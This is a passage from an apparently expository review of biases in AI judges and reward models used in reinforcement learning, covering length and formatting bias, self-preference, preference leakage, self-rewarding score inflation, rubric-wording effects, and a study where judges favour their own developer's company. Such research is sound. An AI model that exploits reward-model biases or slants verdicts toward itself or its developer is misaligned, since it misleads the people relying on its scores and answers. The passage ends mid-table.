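*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a trained model can follow the length preference left in its reward. The reward came from a fixed scoring model that favoured short answers, and four training runs differed only in how much of this preference the researchers corrected. Answers became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the full correction. In the two runs with intermediate corrections, they became 4% shorter in one and 13% longer in the other. The full correction evidently overcorrected for the preference it should have removed.

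Answer length can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes some of these changes to the loss functions (the quantities that training minimizes) of methods such as GRPO. The choice of prompts also mattered, as one model's answers grew longer when it was trained on two prompt sets together but became very short when it was trained on only one of them.

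### Early experiments with length as the reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length alone. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, on web questions, technical questions and dialogue. Their reward models learned from human labels, upvotes and synthetic preferences, not from a judge's verdicts.

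Answers to web questions grew from 100 tokens to 230. Comparing only answers of similar length left 2% of the reward gain for web questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On web questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward. In dialogue, the length-only model won 64% of the time and the model trained on the real reward won 63%. The evaluator simulated human preferences using OpenAI models, which may favour length. But such a bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time on web questions and 52% in dialogue.

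Attempts to stop answers from growing longer often failed. On web and technical questions, a length penalty prevented the reward from improving. In dialogue, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model trained with it won only 44% of comparisons against the one trained without it.

Later work shows that a model can improve a great deal without writing more, at least by Arena-Hard's standard. A method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that rescales rewards kept Qwen3-8B's answers at 1,178 tokens while its Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models, whose developers had trained them to ignore length, overcorrect for it.

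### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how a formatting bias in preference data affects the trained model. They removed answers with bold text or lists from a set of GPT-4 preferences, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, making 0.7% of the data bold pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

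The researchers then used a reward model with both planted biases to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. In offline DPO, all the answers come from the starting model, while in iterative DPO, the partly trained model writes new ones in each round. The last two rows of the table show comparison models that other developers trained from the same starting model without the planted pairs.

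| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, planted biases | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, planted biases | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO, planted biases | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, no planted biases | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO, no planted biases | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO increased formatting much more than offline DPO did with the same number of prompts. After the first round, which used a third of the prompts, the iterative model already used about as much formatting as the fully trained offline model. Later rounds added more because the reward model was ranking answers from a model that already formatted heavily.

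The table can't show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs, since the comparison models also use a lot of formatting. Their developers used more preference data, which may have naturally contained the same biases. A better-controlled experiment used offline DPO on a different Llama model and changed only the reward model. Even the reward model without planted pairs increased both kinds of formatting, but adding bold pairs increased bold text further.

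A reward model can also change the answers that users see without further training of the model that writes them. In best-of-n sampling, that model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both biases planted, the share of chosen answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased to 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are smaller than the largest ones in the table, probably because best-of-n can only choose among answers that the unchanged model writes.

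### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without retraining the reward model. They collect many scored answers, fit a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtract the curve's value from each score:

$$r_{\text{calibrated}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat{r}(|y|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\hat{r}(|y|)$ is the typical reward at that length. An answer that scores 3 when others of its length average 2.5 gets a calibrated score of 0.5. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

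The researchers used the calibrated scores to choose pairs for DPO and compared the results with those from a simple penalty of 0.001 per character. These results are for one of their two reward models. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning a statistical model estimates how often each system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The benchmark score is an average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

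| Reward used to train | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Characters | Benchmarks | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| With length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

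Calibration removed most or all of the growth in length and improved the other scores relative to the original reward. The simple penalty also produced most of the gain for Llama. However, a length-controlled win rate adjusts for length across all prompts, so it gives little information about whether the model now cuts short the answers that need detail.

The method assumes that, on average, quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers are better, the curve includes some of that quality, so subtracting the curve penalizes them. Huang and colleagues therefore let developers subtract only part of the curve. For the Llama model in the table, subtracting 60% of it gave a win rate of 48.1% and an average answer length of 2,194 characters.

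Their tests of the reward models themselves are less convincing. Calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, but the shorter answer is the correct one 60% of the time on that benchmark. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias increased the gain to 3.1 points, which suggests that a preference for short answers raises scores on the benchmark.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration again with five reward models and best-of-n sampling. The calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems,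 all five models favoured longer answers. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so a correction that works on average across prompts can still leave a bias within each group of answers.

### Training the reward model on rewritten answers

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change either the length or the content while keeping the other the same. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but switches to B once A is shortened to B's length, the researchers take this as a sign that A won because of its length. They then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. Of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, they flagged 47% as length-biased.

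Models trained with PPO on the corrected reward wrote answers 45% shorter than models trained on the original one. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while the ordinary win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because a different correction, which separates length and quality into two outputs of the reward model, produced answers of similar length that won just 11.3% of the time.

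The correction seems to have removed a useful cue along with the bias. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, about the level of guessing. It rose on the other three categories, but only to between 49% and 53%. In a separate test on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The researchers didn't run the same test on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, so this result doesn't rule out a new bias against answers that need to be long.

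Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs by adding a bias to the answer that people had rejected. After training on 1,000 such pairs for length, the reward models chose the longer version about 45% of the time, down from 60%. People chose it 34% of the time. The models' disagreement with individual human choices fell by 3.4 points, within the margin of error of about 14 points. For structure, the same method reduced a preference that had already matched people's, and disagreement with human choices rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, also within the margin of error. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected rewards.

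Zhang, Xiong and colleagues reduced a reward model's preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% by separating formatting and quality into two outputs. The model's accuracy on RewardBench didn't fall, but the researchers had removed the test pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the test couldn't show whether the model still favored a list when it was useful. Deleting formatted answers from the preference data is simpler, but it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate.

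### Penalizing length directly

The effect of a length penalty depends on its design. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) tried three designs to control how much a model reasons before answering. A reward for the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero. A two-sided penalty, which discouraged reasoning that was either too short or too long, cut the length by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which set no target length. Length penalties may affect answers differently from reasoning. In the five-judge study, a penalty halved answer length and raised the score on the test with a short limit.

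Lamparth and colleagues measured the side effects of a length penalty. They used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four seeds for each setting. The highest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, although multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable as a sign of whether its answers were correct. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

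The researchers attribute the extra confidence to the length penalty, which discourages the model from using words to hedge, and to reward models' existing tendency to favour confident answers. The penalty shortened answers as intended, so checking length alone would not have revealed the increase in confidence.

Other corrections can have similar side effects. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared a reward model with a version that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. In the retrained version, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

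Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the model towards another bias. Their proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. Every possible test score is then identical, but the trained models range from better with no side effects to worse. Testing the trained model's own answers for several features besides the corrected one can distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with such a test, and none of those studies measured how confident the resulting answers were.

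## Self-preference and judges related to the model they train

A judge has self-preference if it tends to favour its own answers, or those of related models, over equally good answers from other sources. In AI feedback, the judge is often related to the model being trained. Bai et al. and Lee et al., for example, both trained models on the verdicts of judges from the models' own developers.

A judge could pick its own answer for at least four reasons. It may recognize the text as its own, it may repeat the mistake it made when answering, the wording may be familiar to it, or the answer may be better. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers does not separate these reasons.

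### Recognizing its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from other models'. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

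The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Models that they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend, so a third property could cause both. Swapping the author labels on the summaries is a more direct test because the text stays the same. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference.

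Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference using prewritten text, so judges could not favor their own wording. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story ideas, 30 times, then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, overall self-preference disappeared. (They left out two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores.) However, labeling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another language model's, raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, whoever had made it.

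Judges in AI feedback don't usually see author labels, so hiding them does little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling judges who wrote each answer reduced this gap by about 8%.

### Being right about its own answer

On tasks with an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 97% of the time when it picked its own solution, but it also picked its own solution 86% of the time when that solution was wrong.

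Even the 86% doesn't establish self-preference. A problem that the judge got wrong is probably one on which it would misjudge anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer, kept the better answer the same, and measured the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

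Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured the old way remained, though the share was higher for some judges. Qwen2.5-72B gave an average probability of 54% to its own wrong answers in mathematics and 34% to those of other models, but this result comes from only 20 examples. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own worse summaries than those of other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so the reversal depends on its judgment.

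Having judges reason before giving a verdict may not reliably reduce self-preference. It reduced the harmful kind in Chen and colleagues' tests, but results with the new control were inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased.

### Sharing the mistake

Roytburg and colleagues' control subtracts any mistake that the judge would also accept from other models. That is the right way to measure self-preference, but training rewards a wrongly accepted answer no matter which model wrote it.

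Precise criteria don't prevent self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. It was right in 97% of its verdicts, so this ratio compares two small error rates. A judge that misunderstood a problem when writing a program could easily misunderstand it the same way when checking the program, without recognizing the program as its own. On simpler criteria, such as a ban on commas, only two of twelve judges favoured themselves by a statistically significant amount.

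Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, weighted by the probabilities they assign to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81% of questions. If they agree on 90.5% instead, κ is 0.5.

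Nine judges, given no answer key, marked written answers to hard questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

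Using a judge from another company may not help much. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. For the same reason, the judges in a jury can all miss the same errors.

Goel and colleagues also had small models label data for 15 tasks and trained larger models on the labels, in 180 runs. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped less, but the correlation between overlap and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 once the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap. The larger models learned from labels, and training on rewards may pass on less of a judge's knowledge, since almost none of the judge's knowledge carried over to new questions in Yue and Vance's experiments.

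### Familiar wording

A language model tends to assign high probability to its own answers. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, so familiar text has low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used perplexity to separate the effect of familiarity from that of authorship. Four of six open models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and the effect was about as strong when the judge had written neither answer.

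The same study reports a large self-preference for GPT-4, but this result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so human errors may account for a fair share of the few remaining pairs. The researchers also couldn't calculate GPT-4's perplexity.

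Familiarity also explains part of the preference for related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers from different models in those families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, although their own vote shares alone would suggest that only Qwen was biased. The average across the four families was 6.7 points.

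Text from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as other text. Controlling for this predictability in a statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also find a model familiar because of the data that trained it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied students, meaning models fine-tuned on answers that another model (the generator) wrote. They tested whether a judge favours a student whose generator is related to the judge in one of three ways:

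- The judge and the generator are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- Both belong to one family, such as GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the generators judge the students' answers in pairs. For generators A and B, let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the win rates that judges A and B give A's student, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ the win rates they give B's student. The preference leakage score simplifies to

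$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_A - a_B}{a_A + a_B} + \frac{b_B - b_A}{b_B + b_A}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself produce a positive score.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students had a similar pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their near-zero scores, because the score can't detect a bias toward a style that both judges share.

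The researchers tested the other kinds of relationship on the Mistral students with GPT and Gemini models:

| Judge and generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
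| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new Mistral student. The judge's preference for its own style was almost as strong after this extra step.

Leakage was worst for the smallest students and on subjective questions such as writing, and lowest in mathematics. It grew with the generator's share of the training data, with no safe threshold. The judges couldn't recognize their own students, with accuracy between 30% and 53%, although a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. For the GPT and Gemini pair, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Familiar style therefore explains the results better than recognition does.

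These scores measure how much a judge favours a student already trained to imitate a related model's answers, not how a judge's reward changes a model. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter in an experiment where the generators only chose between pairs of answers, and the students were trained on those choices using DPO. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. This suggests that students pick up much less of a judge's preferences from its choices than from its written answers. Even the 5.2% may be partly noise, because students that saw four example answers in their prompts, without any training, scored −2.7%. A positive score is also expected even without self-preference, since training on a judge's choices should produce answers that the judge rates highly.

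### When all the answers come from one model

In reinforcement learning, a judge usually compares answers that all come from the model being trained. Suppose the judge is a copy of that model and adds 0.3 to the score of any answer it recognizes as its own. Every answer gets the same bonus, so the bonus cancels out when the answers are compared and doesn't affect the trained model.

The three-judge experiment in *QUBRIC* is consistent with this, since a Qwen model scored about the same whether its judge was a related model or Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the scores might not reveal a change in style.

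The bonus doesn't cancel if the answers come from several models, as they often do in preference datasets. Awuni and colleagues' average of 6.7 points can be used to estimate the possible effect roughly. If a judge picks the related model's answer 56.7% of the time when two answers are equally good, the Bradley–Terry bonus is about 0.27. If 20% of the trained model's answers start out in the related model's style, that share would rise to 25% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 0.1 under the exponential formula. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the preference model learns to reward the style consistently.

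A judge's preference for familiar wording can affect scores even when one model writes every answer. Some answers are more typical of that model, so they get a larger bonus. Training on these scores would make the model's typical phrasing more common, even if the judge never recognizes an author.

### A model that judges itself

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can improve by training on its own judgments. In their helpful dialogue experiment with direct scoring, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). Human raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. Because people did the rating, the gain can't be a result of the model overrating its own answers. A model can evidently judge some answers better than it writes them on a first attempt. However, the judge stayed fixed throughout training,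 so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge changes too.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model being trained is also the judge. In each round, it scores its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences using DPO, and the updated model answers and judges in the next round. The researchers report that its answers and judging both improved from round to round, but they expect the gains to level off.

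Later work found that a model's scores can drift upward during training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to judge, by having it compare its own judgments. After one round, it almost always preferred the judgment that gave the higher score. After two rounds, the average score it gave had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7. When scores bunch near the top, it is harder to tell good answers from better ones.

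*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found similar inflation without any training. GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly criticized and rewrote their own translations, and over ten rounds they increasingly overestimated how much the translations had improved, compared with a separate quality measure. This inflation affects the answers a user receives, but the study doesn't show how training on the same feedback would change a model's weights.

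Repeated rounds could also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's own probability of writing it. With this reward, the exponential formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At β = 1, training squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer's share rises to 69%. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the share reaches 84% after two rounds and 96% after three. The first answer gains share because it was more common at the start, even if it is no better. A real judge also responds to quality, so narrowing should be slower where familiarity is only a small part of the score.

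### Judges with values of their own

A judge might also favour answers that suit its values or its developer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

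In another test, closer to AI feedback, coding agents graded a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

Betley and colleagues didn't train a model on these grades. Such training could plausibly affect a model if the answers carry names or discuss AI companies, because the model can then make its answers more favourable to the judge's developer. But many of the measured biases were small, and a judge has less opportunity to apply them when the answers carry no names and don't discuss AI companies.

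A bias like this may also be hard to remove with reinforcement learning. A forecast about the AI bubble can look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone changes the company's name and compares the answers. A judge that scores one forecast at a time does not make that comparison.

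## How wording and order change a judge's reading of principles

Changing the text of the principles can also change a judge's verdicts. Researchers test this by giving the judge the same answers under two versions of the text. These tests measure only the verdicts and don't include a training run.

Four kinds of change call for different behaviour from a good judge:

| Change | First version | Second version | Should verdicts change? |
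|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn | The counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing | No |
| Scope or emphasis | Prefer the answer with concrete details | Prefer the answer with concrete details, except when the user wants brevity | Only when the user wants brevity |
| Order | Score levels run from 5 down to 1 | Score levels run from 1 up to 5 | No |
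| Combination | The answer that most principles favour wins | The most reliable principle that applies decides | Only when principles conflict |

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A test of rewording needs a baseline for how often verdicts change by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

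Yagubyan also tested two judges on ten of the questions with a second prompt template, running 20 trials per template. The first template described the judge as impartial. The second included a request to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator, plus step-by-step instructions. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

Chance probably accounts for about one of the five. Yagubyan estimates that the majority verdict from 20 trials matches the majority from 50 about 97% of the time, so the majorities from two sets of 20 would differ in about 6% of cases. The sample is also so small that the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. The answers were close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes verdicts easier to change. The second template's step-by-step instructions also make it more than a paraphrase.

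Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, controlled the meaning more carefully. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations, each in four forms. The affirmative and negated forms mean the same thing, as in the counselor example above. The other two forms also mean the same thing as each other. One applies a requirement only if the client has not asked for advice, and the other states the requirement and then makes an exception for clients who have asked for it. Six inexpensive models from three companies used the criteria, in Korean and in English, to judge 60 conversations and 144 short test cases.

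Judges gave different verdicts on two equivalent criteria in 11–15% of cases. In the short test cases with English criteria, the rate ranged from 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With Korean criteria, it ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Some of these differences are noise, since GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent judge when Han and Kim repeated the same request.

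Complex phrasing also made judges disagree with one another more. The odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms as for the affirmative form. Part of this increase could come from the conditions, which give the judge more to decide. The negated form adds no conditions, yet in the short test cases it lowered agreement between judges from a κ of 0.89 to 0.78 in English and from 0.83 to 0.51 in Korean.

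For example, under the negated Korean criterion, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked a conversation as a violation even though the counselor did summarize at the end, citing the summary as the reason. It had read the conversation correctly but applied the rule backwards. For this criterion, Han and Kim found 25 cases in which a judge's verdict differed between the two Korean forms but not between the English ones. In 23 of them, the negated Korean form produced the verdict that disagreed with the other three. An inverted rule is a systematic error, and a model trained on such verdicts would receive a lower reward for doing what the developer asked.

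Claude wrote all the criteria and test cases, and no person checked them before the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5's low rate in Korean could therefore partly reflect familiarity with the text.

### Changing what a principle covers

When a developer changes the meaning of a principle, some verdicts ought to change. Larger edits changed more verdicts in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of the HealthBench medical test adapted for Japan. Its developers graded the same answers under two sets of criteria, one of them localized. On criteria with identical text and weights, 7.3% of verdicts changed, which is the noise level. On criteria with edited text, 17.7% changed. The rate was 10.7% for new machine translations, close to the noise level, and 25.5% for adaptations specific to Japan.

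Verdicts changed on 51.8% of the criteria that had new weights. A weight shouldn't affect whether an answer meets a criterion, so the developers had probably also changed what many of those criteria required.

The judge was right to change its verdict on answers to a question about acute chest pain when the criteria were localized. The older criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that requirement, but 48 met the localized version, which requires the Japanese number. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the older criteria and 0.84 under the localized ones.

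A judge can also keep the same verdict when a change to the criterion or the answer should reverse it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and kept the answers the same. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model. In a separate test, they kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of pairs.

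Some of these failures could come from flaws in the test, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, though the researchers did a manual check. The judge is also small and old by current standards. Still, the result suggests that stability alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that ignored the principles altogether would pass every paraphrase test.

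### Reordering

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* identified a tendency in judges to favour a score because of its place in the rubric. This bias varies between judges. With five scores shown in balanced orders, a judge with no order preference would pick each place 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, gpt-oss-20b picked the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B had the opposite bias, picking the first place 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. The larger gpt-oss-120b was close to even.

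Changing only the rubric order changed which of four models' answers ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. The effect therefore differs between answers to the same prompt, so GRPO would not cancel it entirely. Many of the changed rankings may involve answers that were nearly tied.

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. Averaging scores over random orders of the score levels worked about as well as averaging over balanced ones. For judges that benefited, about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging ten orders came from the first three. But averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong order bias.

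*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing scores from highest to lowest and labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. But the direction of the bias depends on the judge, so one order is unlikely to suit every judge.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had GPT-4o-mini score essays, summaries and short descriptions of data under an original rubric, a reversed one and a paraphrased one. Their example paraphrase of a clarity criterion replaces "crystal clear and completely logical" with "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". They say the reversed rubric changes the order of the criteria, but their example reverses the score levels.

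Results tended to shift more with methods in which the judge reads the rubric directly than with one that first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist of about 20 items. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the share of possible points earned determines the score. For example, five items with 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 points earn 6 of 10, which is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and rounds to 3. The checklist may not be the only reason this method was steadier, because Hong and colleagues also adjusted its scores to match 200 examples scored by people. They also measured agreement with human scores under each rubric, which can stay constant while individual verdicts change.

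### Combining several principles

Suppose a judge has three principles: prefer the more complete answer, prefer bullet points, and prefer professional language. Answer A is more complete, while answer B has the bullet points and the professional tone. The judge will choose B if it takes a majority vote of the principles, but A if it follows the applicable principle that best predicts what people want and that principle is completeness. The principles don't specify which rule the judge should use.

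Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this choice matters. They built on a method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024). In that method, a language model reads existing preferences and proposes principles that could explain them, which reverses the usual process of using principles to produce preferences.

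Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes the principles. The annotator takes one principle and one pair of answers at a time and votes for the first answer, the second, or, if the principle doesn't apply, neither. The executor turns the full list into a single verdict. In ordinary AI feedback, people usually write the principles, and the judge does the other two jobs in one step that nobody sees.

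The researchers tested 18 combinations of three sets of human preferences and six models. For each combination, they selected 30 principles, then compared a language model acting as the executor with simple rules that use only the annotator's votes. They also tried a procedure that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing the discoverer cases where they succeeded and failed. A typical original principle was to prefer "more specific and professional language", while a typical one produced by the procedure was to prefer concrete details, with a stated exception.

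| Executor | Matches human choices, original principles | After rewriting | Agrees with the language model, original principles | After rewriting |
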